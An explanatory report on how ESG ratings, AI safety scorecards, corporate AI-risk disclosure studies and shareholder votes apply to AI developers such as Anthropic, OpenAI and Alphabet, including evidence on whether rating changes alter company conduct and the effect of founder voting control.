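Sustainalytics placed Meta's controversy over harm to users in Category 4 for impact but only Category 3 for financial risk. The ESG Risk Rating now reflects only the financial severity of controversies, so it leaves out some of what Sustainalytics knows about harm to the public. Incidents in Categories 1 and 2 no longer count towards the rating, so OpenAI's record up to May 2026 would not by itself have worsened its rating.

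These categories affect investment because most sustainable funds, which together manage about $3.5 trillion, exclude companies with severe controversies. None of the private developers had a controversy serious enough for exclusion.

A company may also have few recorded controversies because it has received little scrutiny. Disputes about corporate governance rank sixth among controversies at listed American companies and eleventh at the private companies. Anti-competitive practices make up 15 percent of controversies at listed software companies but under 3 percent at the private companies. Sustainalytics attributes the difference in antitrust cases mainly to regulation lagging behind new business models, and expects scrutiny of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic to increase when they go public.

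Climate reporting has the same gap. In August 2026 Fortune found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions, set a net-zero target or published a sustainability report, though Anthropic had joined a coalition that funds carbon removal. Caldecott searched Anthropic's later share filing and found no figures for energy, emissions or water. A gas-powered campus in West Virginia, reportedly meant for Anthropic, has a proposed air permit that would allow it to emit up to about 11 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Actual emissions may be much lower, but outsiders have little other data.

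### What companies disclose about AI risk

Gaps in corporate reports become gaps in ratings. In *Unmitigated?*, the most thorough attempt to measure those gaps, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied 200 of the world's largest listed companies. They took the 100 largest by market value in December 2025 and drew 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and checked whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. A language model did the first round of coding, and people reviewed every result.

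Of the 100 largest companies, 32 percent did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62 percent did not (95 percent confidence interval, 54 to 70 percent). Five risks made up over half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity.

Saeri and colleagues judged whether companies were mentioning the right risks by using a separate survey of 272 experts, who rated each risk over three rounds. The experts expected some of the worst harms by 2030 to come from dangerous capabilities, developers racing at the expense of safety, and the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI. Almost no company acknowledged any of these risks. The experts' ratings are only opinions about events that mostly have not happened, but even if they are too pessimistic, it is striking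 that so few companies mentioned these risks.

Among the developers of general-purpose AI in the sample, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Companies whose role the experts considered most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to mention it. The sample probably contains few developers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the gap between them.

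Law may explain part of the gap, because companies writing for their lawyers and shareholders will tend to mention the risks that could get them sued. Discrimination and privacy have statutes, regulators and a history of lawsuits, while misalignment has very little of this. Saeri and colleagues cite earlier research on annual filings, which found that American companies mainly discussed legal and competitive concerns when they wrote about AI.

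The study counts an acknowledgement even if the company describes no response, so the 85 percent figure does not mean that developers are doing much about discrimination. A company may also manage a risk without mentioning it publicly. The sample includes only listed companies, so it leaves out several developers of the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic publishes risk reports and accounts of incidents, so it might have done better than the listed companies.

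Existing rules do little to fill this gap in disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires notices to users and technical documents for regulators, but it does not make companies report publicly on the AI risks they face or create. The Hiroshima AI Process, an international reporting framework for developers, is voluntary, and nobody verifies what companies submit.

### Scorecards made for AI

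Several research and advocacy groups have tried to assess developers on questions that ESG ratings barely touch. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index. The institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) gives July 2025 scores for how five developers organise decisions about risk. Selected scores follow, in percent.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
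|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear owner for every key risk | 25 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 75 |
| Management-level risk committee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Protocol for go/no-go decisions | 75 | 50 | 50 | 75 | 10 |
| Escalation procedure for incidents | 75 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 75 |
| Executive risk officer with enough resources | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk governance overall | 48 | 38 | 16 | 15 | 23 |

Unlike the ESG ratings, these scores cover release decisions directly. A go/no-go protocol sets out how a company decides whether to proceed with a step such as releasing a model. Meta scores the same as Anthropic on this measure, although its overall score is less than a third of Anthropic's.

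The criteria assess whether a company has defined a procedure, but a company can define one and then ignore it. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, scored 75 percent for naming risk owners and 75 percent for its escalation procedure, well ahead of Google DeepMind on both. It scored only 4 percent on a group of criteria about advice and challenge, which concern whether anyone inside the company is in a position to question its decisions. Procedures are less useful if nobody has the standing to object when the company breaks them.

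Small differences in wording also matter. Anthropic scored 0 for a management-level risk committee in July 2025, while Sustainalytics credited it with a board-level safety committee in November 2026. Both assessments could be correct, since executives and directors are different people with different powers. But an investor who saw only one assessment would get a different impression of the company from an investor who saw only the other.

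The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), has the narrower purpose of checking whether developers publish specific facts about their models. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from December 2025, gives Anthropic a point for disclosing how it acquires training data. The evidence is a document Anthropic released with its Claude 4 models. The document lists public web pages, data from third parties and contractors, data from users who agreed to share it, and data the company generated itself.

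The index awards that point for disclosure, regardless of whether Anthropic had a right to use the material. A company can be open about a practice that a court later finds unlawful. Authors and other creators have sued AI developers over this question, and Sustainalytics counts those disputes against the developers. An advantage of scoring only disclosure is that anyone can read the document and check whether the index scored it correctly, which few ESG scores allow.

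Unlike Sustainalytics, Caldecott and Jakob Thomä asked what Anthropic might do to society. Their Oxford framework, Silicon Boundaries, lists 45 thresholds beyond which they think AI's contribution to instability outweighs its benefits. The thresholds cover areas such as jobs, elections, mental health, surveillance and financial stability. Caldecott and Thomä found that Anthropic's business is directly relevant to 20 of them. It may ease pressure on 4, add pressure on 8, and have mixed effects on the other 8.

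They credit Anthropic for refusing to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and for its safeguards against help with biological and chemical weapons. They also credit it for letting two of its outside evaluators, METR and SecureBio, publish findings without its approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. Their criticisms are the continuous release of new models, the displacement of workers, and an incentive to fill the enormous computing capacity it has ordered.

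The counts are a poor basis for an overall verdict because a small effect on one threshold counts as much as a very large effect on another. Eight negatives and four positives therefore do not show that Anthropic does more harm than good. The negatives and positives are most useful as a list of questions for the company. The assessment also rests largely on Anthropic's public record and commitments, and some of the positives depend on the company keeping its promises. Caldecott notes that its Public Benefit Fund could support displaced workers "if it pays out".

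### Whether the scores agree, and whether developers respond

The Future of Life Institute and Sustainalytics rank developers differently. Both tables above include Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet, if Google DeepMind is counted as Alphabet. Sustainalytics puts Alphabet in a better category than Anthropic, while the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic three times Google DeepMind's score for risk governance. Both put Meta at or near the bottom, but apparently for different reasons, since Sustainalytics was concerned with the company's social media business and the institute with its handling of AI risk.

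Three companies are too few for a meaningful correlation, and some of the scores are more than a year apart. The two assessments can still reasonably disagree because they measure different things. A developer that takes on a lot of risk but is fairly well organised to handle it can lead a governance scorecard and still get a bad ESG rating. Alphabet can do the reverse because most of its business is advertising.

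OpenAI is another example. It came second of the five on risk governance but had more recorded incidents than most of the private companies that Sustainalytics tracked. This may be partly because ChatGPT has so many users, who would make more complaints even if the product were no more dangerous than its rivals. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to treat a well-written policy as evidence of safe products.

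It is hard to find evidence that any of these scores has changed a developer's practice. Sustainalytics' rating of Anthropic was only a few weeks old in early December 2026, too recent to expect much effect. Companies have also not shown much interest in being assessed. Saeri and colleagues emailed 173 of the companies in their sample to invite them to correct mistakes or add missing documents, and 16 replied. This is weak evidence of indifference, because the researchers could not penalise companies for ignoring them.

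Compulsory reporting has a better record. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to European peers after a rule required them to report those emissions. Emissions have an agreed unit, however, and regulators writing a similar rule for AI would first have to decide what companies should measure.

Caldecott wants investors to press Anthropic to publish its energy use, emissions and water consumption. If the company starts publishing emissions, it will be hard to tell whether investors or any scorecard influenced the decision, because California law will require the figures anyway.

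## Whether a change of rating changes a company's conduct

A rating can change a company's conduct only if investors or customers treat the company differently because of it and its managers decide that responding is worthwhile. Economists have tested most of these steps on listed companies in general. Rating changes clearly affect which funds own a company's shares and probably affect share prices, but there is much less evidence that they improve conduct.

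### How a rating could reach managers

The usual theory runs through the stock market and has four steps.

1. A company's rating changes. This rewards good conduct only if the rating follows conduct. MSCI's grades also change for other reasons, such as a new method or better competitors.
2. Funds buy or sell the shares. Enough money has to follow that particular rater.
3. The share price moves. If plenty of investors don't care about ESG, a slight discount is enough to make them buy whatever the funds sell, and the price hardly changes.
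4. Managers respond. They have to care about the share price, and restoring the rating has to cost less than living with a lower one.

A lower share price raises a company's cost of capital, because the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. In theory, poorly rated companies should therefore invest less and grow more slowly, and some should improve their conduct to win investors back.

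A downgrade could also influence a company by damaging its reputation. Customers might leave and regulators might scrutinize the company more closely, even if no investors sold their shares. But customers and regulators would have to hear about the downgrade, and they are more likely to hear about the accident or lawsuit that led to it.

### What followed 4,679 rating changes

Berg, Heeb and Kölbel (2024), in *The economic impact of ESG ratings*, tested every step of the stock market theory. They followed 3,665 listed American companies through 4,679 changes of MSCI grade (2,546 upgrades and 2,133 downgrades) between February 2013 and September 2020. In an event study, they compared companies around the month of a rating change with companies whose rating did not change at that time. They also controlled for lasting differences between companies and for anything that affected the whole market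 in a given month.

The detailed results below come from the paper's March 2023 version. The abstract of the 2024 version reports the same main findings, including the 2.37 percent fall. An abnormal return is the part of a share's return that the company's characteristics and the market do not explain.

| Outcome | After a downgrade | After an upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership by ESG funds, two years later | −13.1% | +17.1% |
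| Abnormal return over one year | −2.37% | no significant effect |
| Largest abnormal return | −3.78%, at 19 months | +2.62%, at 22 months |
| Capital expenditure over two years | no significant effect | no significant effect |
| Environmental practice | no improvement | no clear change |
| Social practice | no improvement | no clear change |
| Governance practice | improved | slackened |

The result on fund ownership is the most secure. In the year before a rating change, fund ownership of the affected companies moved in parallel with that of other companies, so the funds do not seem to have been reacting to something earlier. The effect disappeared when the researchers assigned rating changes to random dates, and it remained after they accounted for media scandals around the same time.

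In the study, ESG funds followed MSCI's ratings more closely than those from Sustainalytics, Moody's, ISS or S&P Global. Once a company's MSCI score was taken into account, the other four ratings did not help predict how much of the company ESG funds owned. If that still holds, American ESG funds will pay more attention to MSCI's grade for Anthropic than to Sustainalytics' High rating.

The funds also took up to two years to adjust. Investors who thought a downgrade signaled a change in profits would have sold much sooner, so Berg, Heeb and Kölbel think most fund managers were following their funds' rules, such as a minimum average grade. The managers responded mainly to the letter grade. A large change in the underlying score had no more effect than a small one, and it made no difference whether the company's own practices had changed much. A company whose grade rose because its competitors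 got worse could expect about as much new money as one that had reformed, which weakens the incentive to reform. The researchers in MIT Sloan's report believe that MSCI's committees often keep a company's score just below the next letter grade, which would weaken the incentive further, but MSCI denies this.

### How much money moves

A fall of 13.1 percent sounds large, but ESG funds owned very little to begin with. On average they held 0.063 percent of a company's shares:

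0.063% × 0.131 ≈ 0.008% of the company

For a company worth $10 billion, that means ESG funds sold about $825,000 of shares over two years.

This average counts small and large companies equally, but ESG funds held relatively more of the large ones. In September 2020 they owned $71 billion of shares in companies worth $36 trillion in total, or about 0.2 percent. On that basis, ESG funds would sell about 0.026 percent of a company's shares after a downgrade. For Anthropic, which was worth $965 billion in May 2026, that would be about $250 million, less than one three-thousandth of what it has committed to spend on computing power.

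The study counted only funds that invest in American shares and have a word such as "ESG", "sustain" or "green" in their name or strategy, so these figures leave out some investors who use ratings, including foreign funds and many pension funds. But even if ten times as much money responded, a downgrade would move less than 0.1 percent of the average company's shares.

The size of the fall in share prices is therefore puzzling. For the $10 billion company, a return 2.37 percent lower amounts to $237 million, nearly 300 times the value of the shares that ESG funds sold. Many other investors may have sold too, or something else may have hurt these companies around the time of the downgrade. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel could not establish whether the funds' selling caused the fall. But they found that the fall was much larger after 2016, and ESG funds' holdings grew rapidly from 2018, which fits the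 idea that ratings matter more when investors use them to direct more money.

### What companies did about it

*Is ESG a Sideshow?* (Kräussl, Rauh and Stefanova, 2025) found that companies did not cut capital spending after a downgrade or increase it after an upgrade. Companies did change how they raised money after their scores rose, issuing more shares and taking on less debt, by similar amounts. The researchers used the ratings that investors could see at the time. They warn that the standard data, which raters often revise afterwards, can make it look as if better ratings lead companies to accumulate more assets.

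Hong found in *The Dark Side of ESG Information* that smaller American companies invested less after the rating firm Refinitiv began to cover them. This gives little support to the theory that ratings change conduct by raising the cost of capital, because Hong attributes the fall to lower expected cash flows instead.

Governance was the only area where companies seemed to change their conduct in response to a rating change. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel measured practice with MSCI's management scores, which leave out a company's exposure to risk. Governance scores had been falling before downgrades and rose afterwards. The researchers suggest that managers chose the cheapest way to restore a rating, since new board rules usually cost less than cleaner factories and cause fewer arguments.

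Part of this pattern could be chance. Governance scores feed into the rating, so MSCI is most likely to downgrade a company when its governance score is unusually low, and unusually low scores tend to recover by themselves. Likewise, unusually high scores tend to fall back after an upgrade. But environmental and social scores also feed into the rating and did not recover after downgrades, so chance is probably not the whole explanation.

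### When the method changes but the company does not

A downgrade often coincides with bad news about the company, which makes it hard to tell whether investors are reacting to the downgrade or the news. Changes in a rater's method avoid this problem because they alter ratings while the companies stay the same.

Refinitiv scores companies by comparing them with others in their industry:

score = (companies that do worse + half of those that do equally well) ÷ all companies compared

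Refinitiv counts the company itself among those that do equally well, and each of those counts as half. Suppose a company does better than four of the ten companies in its industry. Its score is 4.5 ÷ 10, or 0.45, which Refinitiv calls satisfactory. If Refinitiv then adds ten smaller companies, eight of which do worse, the score rises to 12.5 ÷ 20, or about 0.63, which Refinitiv calls good.

From 2015, Refinitiv extended its coverage from about 1,000 American companies to 3,000. According to Choi, Ferri and Macciocchi, in *Do Investors Fixate on ESG Ratings?*, the ratings of companies it already covered rose by an average of 19.3 percentage points because they were now compared with companies that performed worse. ESG funds became more likely to buy shares in the companies whose ratings rose, and index funds accounted for most of the effect. These companies' toxic releases, greenhouse gas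 emissions, legal violations and boards did not change, and neither did the number of environmental and social proposals from their shareholders.

Sustainalytics reversed its scale in 2018, so that low scores became good instead of high ones. Shell and Microsoft had both scored 75 under the old method. Under the new one, Shell scored 34 (High risk) and Microsoft scored 13.8 (Low risk). Anyone who didn't know about the reversal would have thought Microsoft had been downgraded more than Shell.

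Many small investors seem to have missed it. Rzeźnik and colleagues studied how investors reacted when the new scores appeared on two popular financial websites in October 2019. A typical drop in a company's number (one standard deviation) lowered its stock return by about 1 percent a month, even among companies whose ranking had stayed the same or improved. Users of the trading app Robinhood sold the shares, while mutual funds, which could have seen the new scores a year earlier, did not react. Prices recovered within five months. In the meantime, some of the affected companies bought back their underpriced shares, which was sensible but unrelated to the environment or society.

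Kim, Li and Wu (2026), in *Carbon Offsets*, studied the same change of method, but starting in late 2018, when Sustainalytics' clients received it. The change moved companies up or down by an average of 20 percentiles within their industries. Unlike Rzeźnik and colleagues, they found that ESG funds and other institutions reduced their holdings of downgraded companies. The two results are compatible, because professional investors had the new ratings a year before the public did.

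Kim and colleagues also found real changes in conduct, so their study is some of the best evidence in favour of ratings. Downgraded companies that could cut their own emissions cheaply tended to do so. Those facing higher costs mostly bought carbon offsets, which are credits for reductions that others have made. On average, these companies offset a further 41 to 57 percent of their direct emissions compared with similar companies that kept their rating.

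Most of these offsets were cheap and of low quality, though offsets can pay for real reductions. Listed companies paid less than $4 a credit for 70 percent of the offsets they used, and cutting their own emissions would have cost about forty times as much as the average offset. Companies without a board committee or similar body overseeing ESG bought more offsets after a downgrade, but not better ones. Yet companies that relied on low-quality offsets regained their ratings and institutional shareholders, much like companies that had cut their own emissions. Companies that did neither saw no such recovery.

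Companies may also be able to raise a score without doing even that much. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024), in *ESG Ratings Management*, used Sustainalytics' monthly data from 2009 to 2019 and found that when the firm gave a criterion more weight, companies' scores on it rose in the same month, faster than most companies could reform. The rise was about 14 percent of a typical change for each extra percentage point of weight. It did not predict fewer damaging incidents over the next year and was almost unrelated to later releases of toxic chemicals.

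Sustainalytics sends companies a draft of their report for comment, so they can argue for a better score. The effect was strongest for criteria about preparedness, many of which ask whether a company has a policy on a subject such as data privacy or money laundering, and a basic policy can be written in an afternoon. Sustainalytics might instead have changed how it measured a criterion when it changed the weight, but that would not explain why scores rose much more consistently than they fell.

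*Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (2024) reports a similar result. Companies whose ratings fell when Refinitiv revised its method in 2020 improved their reporting and set up committees, although that trend may have begun before the revision. A new committee could be the start of real oversight, but it is also among the easier changes for a rater to see.

### Bad news seems to work better than bad grades

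Gantchev, Giannetti and Li (2022) give the most encouraging account of investor pressure in *Does Money Talk?*. They studied listed companies around the world after negative news about their environmental or social conduct, such as pollution or poor working conditions at a supplier. They classed an institutional investor as environmentally and socially conscious if the companies it held over the previous two years had ESG ratings in the top third.

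These investors sold very little. An average amount of bad news in a quarter reduced their stake in a company by 0.17 percentage points, and the share price fell by only about 0.1 percent over five days. But companies with more of these investors later improved more if their managers were paid partly in shares. After an average rise in bad environmental news, a company whose conscious ownership was one standard deviation higher cut its greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue by 36.5 percent more than other companies. After bad environmental and social news, such companies improved their scores by 7.2 percent more.

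Gantchev and colleagues think that managers responded to the threat of further selling. When a few investors sell after one incident, managers may fear that many more will sell after the next, so a small sale can have a large effect. This is a good answer to the argument that ESG funds own too little to influence companies.

Berg, Heeb and Kölbel may have found no comparable improvement for several reasons. Their sample was entirely American, and they counted only funds with an explicit ESG label. Managers also learn from news what to fix, whereas a downgrade may reflect many small changes, some outside the company's control. A scandal can attract regulators and lawyers as well as investors. Gantchev and colleagues compared companies with different shareholders, which helps to isolate the investors' effect, but ESG-conscious investors may choose companies that were more ready to improve.

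Clear demands from investors also seem to help. Heeb describes an experiment in which an index provider wrote to 300 of 1,227 international companies and asked them to commit publicly to a science-based climate target or face gradual removal from its climate indexes. A year later, 21.0 percent of them had committed, compared with 15.7 percent of the others. The 300 were chosen at random, so this is strong evidence that the letter increased commitments. But a commitment is only a promise, and most of the companies that got the letter did not make one.

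The evidence on reputation is mixed. University of Geneva's *The Impact of Negative ESG News on Firms’ Long-Term Performance* summarises research showing that financial analysts cut their profit forecasts after ESG incidents, mainly because they expected lower sales. Gantchev and colleagues found that sales fell only slightly in countries where people care more about ESG issues. Companies that sold more in those countries did not improve more than others after bad news. Customers may not have heard about the incident, or may have found switching too much trouble.

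### Why AI developers are harder to move

None of these studies covers AI developers separately. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel's data end in 2020, before Anthropic existed, and nobody can complete a two-year study of Anthropic as a listed company before late 2028. For now, the best approach is to check whether the conditions that mattered for other companies also hold for AI developers.

ESG funds have had little influence over the leading private developers because these companies had no publicly traded shares for a fund to sell. Much of their money has come from private funding rounds and from strategic investors, which invest partly for business reasons. A cloud company that owns part of a developer and also sells it computing power has good reason to keep its shares after a downgrade. Investor demand has also been strong, and Anthropic's valuation roughly doubled in the spring of 2026.

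ESG funds can gain influence over a developer once it goes public, and developers need so much capital that the cost of raising it matters to them. Suppose a developer planned to sell $50 billion of new shares and a downgrade lowered the price by 2.37 percent, the average effect in the American study. The sale would raise about $1.2 billion less. The developer might lose more than that by delaying an important model, so it could reasonably accept the downgrade. A shortage of capital could even worsen the company's conduct if it cut safety research before product work.

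Some of the conditions that Gantchev and colleagues identified are more encouraging. Founders and senior staff at AI developers often own a lot of stock, so they have reason to care about its price. It is less clear whether enough other shareholders would sell over a safety incident, or whether managers expect them to.

Developers could also respond to a downgrade in the way Cornaggia and Cornaggia describe. Much of what raters can see of AI safety is preparedness, such as a published safety framework, a committee or a certificate. After a downgrade, a company might well add more of these, and its rating might recover, without any change in which models it releases.

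### Investors are asking for less

American investors had become less demanding about ESG by 2026, particularly on climate. In August, Insurance Journal's *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street* (2026) reported that many had gone quiet about climate during a political backlash, while regulators had retreated. Its main example was AI companies' silence about their emissions. Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all report emissions and have net-zero targets, and even ExxonMobil has voluntarily published sustainability reports for years. OpenAI and Anthropic had not done the same, although both were preparing to sell shares and might have been expected to court investors.

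The comparison is a little unfair, because the older companies are listed and had faced years of shareholder pressure, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in August. But the missing information matters. Research by the Environmental Integrity Project, a nonprofit, suggests that new gas plants for American data centres could soon cause as much climate pollution as Australia. Ioannis Ioannou of London Business School said that the developers "should absolutely be disclosing".

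If fewer investors now act on ESG ratings, the estimates from 2013 to 2020 probably overstate the effect of a downgrade on an American company today. Disclosure depends less on investors' interest where the law requires it. California requires public and private companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy.

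## Shareholder votes and founder control

Investors who dislike how a company handles AI can keep their shares and press for changes. They can talk to managers in private, publish a letter, put a resolution to a vote at the annual meeting, or vote against directors. Private talks and letters are not binding. Most shareholder resolutions are only advisory, so a board can ignore one even if it wins a majority.

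Director elections have more legal force, but it is limited. At Alphabet, a nominee who fails to win a majority must offer to resign, and the board's governance committee then considers the offer. John Hennessy, who chairs that committee, received the least support of any nominee in 2026, at 85 percent (*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, 2026). *Shareholder Engagement in Flux* (Nowell, Barros and colleagues, 2026) describes a rise in campaigns against directors, but Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that directors generally kept strong support.

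Large funds own shares in thousands of companies and can't study every ballot closely. Many buy voting recommendations from proxy advisers, chiefly ISS and Glass Lewis, which research each item, but the funds are free to vote differently. Cooley found that results in 2026 differed sharply depending on ISS's recommendation, although some of that gap may exist because ISS backs proposals investors would have liked anyway.

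### What investors have asked for on AI

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta account for the overwhelming majority of AI resolutions that American shareholders have voted on, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). In 2026 the number at these three companies reached double digits for the first time, but none passed. The main ones follow, with the percentage of support for each.

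| Company | Request | 2025 | 2026 | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.3 | 12.2 | Existing frameworks are enough |
| Alphabet | Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | – | 9.3 | Its AI principles already reduce the risk |
| Alphabet | Explain how it will meet climate goals as AI uses more power | 8.2 | 7.3 | It already reports on climate |
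| Alphabet | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | – | 3.7 | The board has the expertise and a new risk committee |
| Alphabet | Report on water use in AI development | – | 1.5 | It already reports on water |
| Amazon | Explain how it will meet climate goals as AI uses more power | 20.1 | 18.4 | It already reports on climate |
| Amazon | Set up a council to represent workers on AI | – | about 0 | – |
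| Meta | Report on risks from improper use of outside data in AI | 9.9 | 10.2 | – |
| Meta | Explain how it will meet climate goals as AI uses more power | – | 6.9 | It already reports on climate |

Published percentages can differ slightly because some sources, such as Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026), leave out abstentions.

Average support for AI resolutions at the three companies fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026. The 2026 drop was largely due to new resolutions that few other shareholders supported. Resolutions refiled for a second year got nearly the same support as before.

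The earlier and larger drop fits a wider retreat from ESG. Funds with an ESG or environmental theme took in about $485 billion in 2021 and lost $82 billion in 2025, according to figures in Fortune. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that environmental and social proposals across American companies fell from 482 in the first half of 2025 to 275 in the same period of 2026.

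The resolutions most directly about oversight did especially badly. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board on how it organises itself unless the filer identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. It also suggests that some investors thought Alphabet's audit committee, which met thirteen times in 2025, already had enough to do.

Support for AI resolutions also does not follow the usual political lines. The most popular one at both Alphabet and Meta came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group that wanted to know whether the companies were using other people's data improperly.

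### The arithmetic of founder control

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold Class B shares, which have ten votes each. Class A shares have one vote each, and Class C shares have none. Class B shares make up 6.9 percent of the company's shares and carry 58.9 percent of its votes. Page and Brin together control 52.7 percent of the votes.

If founders cast a share *f* of the votes and oppose a resolution, and total support is *s*, then support among everyone else is:

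support among others = s ÷ (1 − f)

Alphabet's founders hold 52.7 percent of the company's votes, but their share of the votes cast is larger because some other shareholders don't vote. In 2026, shareholders cast 12.37 billion of the 14.18 billion outstanding votes on the resolutions. If the founders voted all their shares, they cast 7.47 billion of those votes, or 60.4 percent.

One resolution asked Alphabet to move to one vote per share within seven years. It got 31.1 percent and failed. Among the other shareholders, support was about 79 percent:

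0.311 ÷ (1 − 0.604) ≈ 0.79

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* gives a higher estimate of 96 percent, which assumes that all Class B shareholders, including those who aren't founders, voted against the resolution. Outsiders cannot calculate the exact figure because Alphabet does not publish results by share class. Under either estimate, a large majority of outside votes supported the resolution, although it lost by more than two to one in the official count.

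The same calculation for the AI resolutions gives a different picture.

| Resolution at Alphabet, 2026 | Official result | Without the founders | Without any Class B votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 31% | 79% | 96% |
| AI training data | 12% | 31% | 38% |
| AI misinformation | 9% | 23% | 29% |
| Climate goals and AI | 7% | 19% | 23% |
| Audit committee and AI | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Water and AI | 2% | 4% | 5% |

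Every AI resolution would have failed even if the founders had not voted, although founder control makes support among outside shareholders look much weaker than it is.

Amazon is a useful comparison because it has one vote per share. Its climate resolution got 18.4 percent, more than twice the official figure at Alphabet or Meta. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls 60.8 percent of its votes, and Barchart reports turnout of just over 92 percent. Support among Meta's other shareholders was therefore roughly 20 percent. Excluding the founders' votes, support for the climate resolution was about equal at all three companies.

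Founder control would decide the outcome if outside investors ever united behind an AI resolution. At Alphabet's 2026 turnout, a proposal backed by every shareholder except the founders would have got 39.6 percent of the vote. With three quarters of those shareholders behind it, it would have got just under 30 percent, which could look like a heavy defeat.

The founders' votes can also keep a resolution off later ballots. A company may exclude a repeat proposal that got less than 5 percent in its first vote. The audit committee resolution fell short with 3.7 percent, although its support among other shareholders was around 10 percent.

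### Concessions before a vote

Vote counts leave out resolutions that investors withdraw after the company offers part of what they asked for. HCA Healthcare, an American hospital company, faced investigations after reports of low staffing. In a proposal, shareholders then asked HCA to make its board's patient safety committee review staffing levels, and the company changed the committee's charter in response, even though the proposal did not win a vote.

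Comparable evidence for AI developers is limited. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the audit committee resolution with getting the company to act before the vote, because Alphabet set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and then cited it in its reply. But Alphabet created the committee about eight months before the meeting, and the account does not show that the company had received the proposal by then. The committee met once in 2025. Investors withdrew three resolutions at Amazon that year after the company tried to exclude them, but Glass Lewis does not report whether Amazon offered anything in return, and the investors may have expected to lose.

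### Which resolutions a company may exclude

Rule 14a-8, a US federal regulation, lets shareholders who own enough stock put proposals on a company's ballot. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, adopted the first version in 1942. Gensler (2022), in *Statement by Chair Gensler on Proposed Amendments to Rule 14a-8*, counted 13 substantive grounds on which a company could exclude a proposal. The company has to justify any exclusion.

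For decades, a company that wanted to leave a shareholder proposal out of its proxy statement would ask the SEC's staff whether they objected. This limited what companies could exclude. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta filed 28 such requests in 2022, lost most of them, and filed only six the next year, according to Open MIC's *Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*.

The SEC dismantled this process in three steps:

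- **November 2025.** Staff stopped judging most requests. A company still had to give notice 80 days before filing its ballot materials, but Mondaq explains that staff would send a letter of "no objection" if the company stated that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion.
- **August 2026.** Staff stopped responding to requests altogether, and Keel, May and colleagues, in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, note that this also ended the letters of no objection.
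- **September 2026.** The SEC (2026) proposed to abolish the rule and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own governing documents.

The September proposal has not taken effect, so the 13 grounds still apply. A shareholder who thinks a company has misused them has to go to court. Haynes Boone (2026) expects lawsuits if the SEC adopts the proposal and advises companies not to count on a permanent change soon.

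The SEC argues that Rule 14a-8 exceeds the agency's legal authority and may have discouraged states from writing their own laws on the subject. *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), from investors who want to keep the rule, calls it a cornerstone of American corporate governance. The SEC also wants to stop accepting notices of exempt solicitation, which investors use to publish their arguments to fellow shareholders before a vote.

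In the first season without review, companies filed over 100 fewer exclusion notices than the year before, while shareholders filed about 20 percent fewer proposals, according to Altiorem's *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty*. But the exclusions fell disproportionately on new and revised proposals, which is bad for investors with questions about AI, since many of their proposals are new.

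In 2025, when SEC staff still reviewed companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals, Amazon tried to exclude twelve. The staff agreed on only five, and four of the twelve reached the ballot. In 2026, without that review, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot.

### The letters about Anthropic's flotation

A company about to sell shares for the first time has no public shareholders to file resolutions, but it needs buyers. In October 2026 Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking him to delay the company's IPO because of growing concerns about safety and security. AFP's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026) notes that Amodei had himself called for the whole industry to slow down.

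SOC Investment Group, an investor group linked to organised labour, pursued the same aim. It asked Anthropic to delay the sale over safety concerns and urged two of the banks handling it, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, to postpone it. On 10 November it also published a letter urging prospective investors to be cautious.

Refusing to buy shares was the strongest move available to investors, so it made sense for them to act before buying. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, and that the company's filing warned that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

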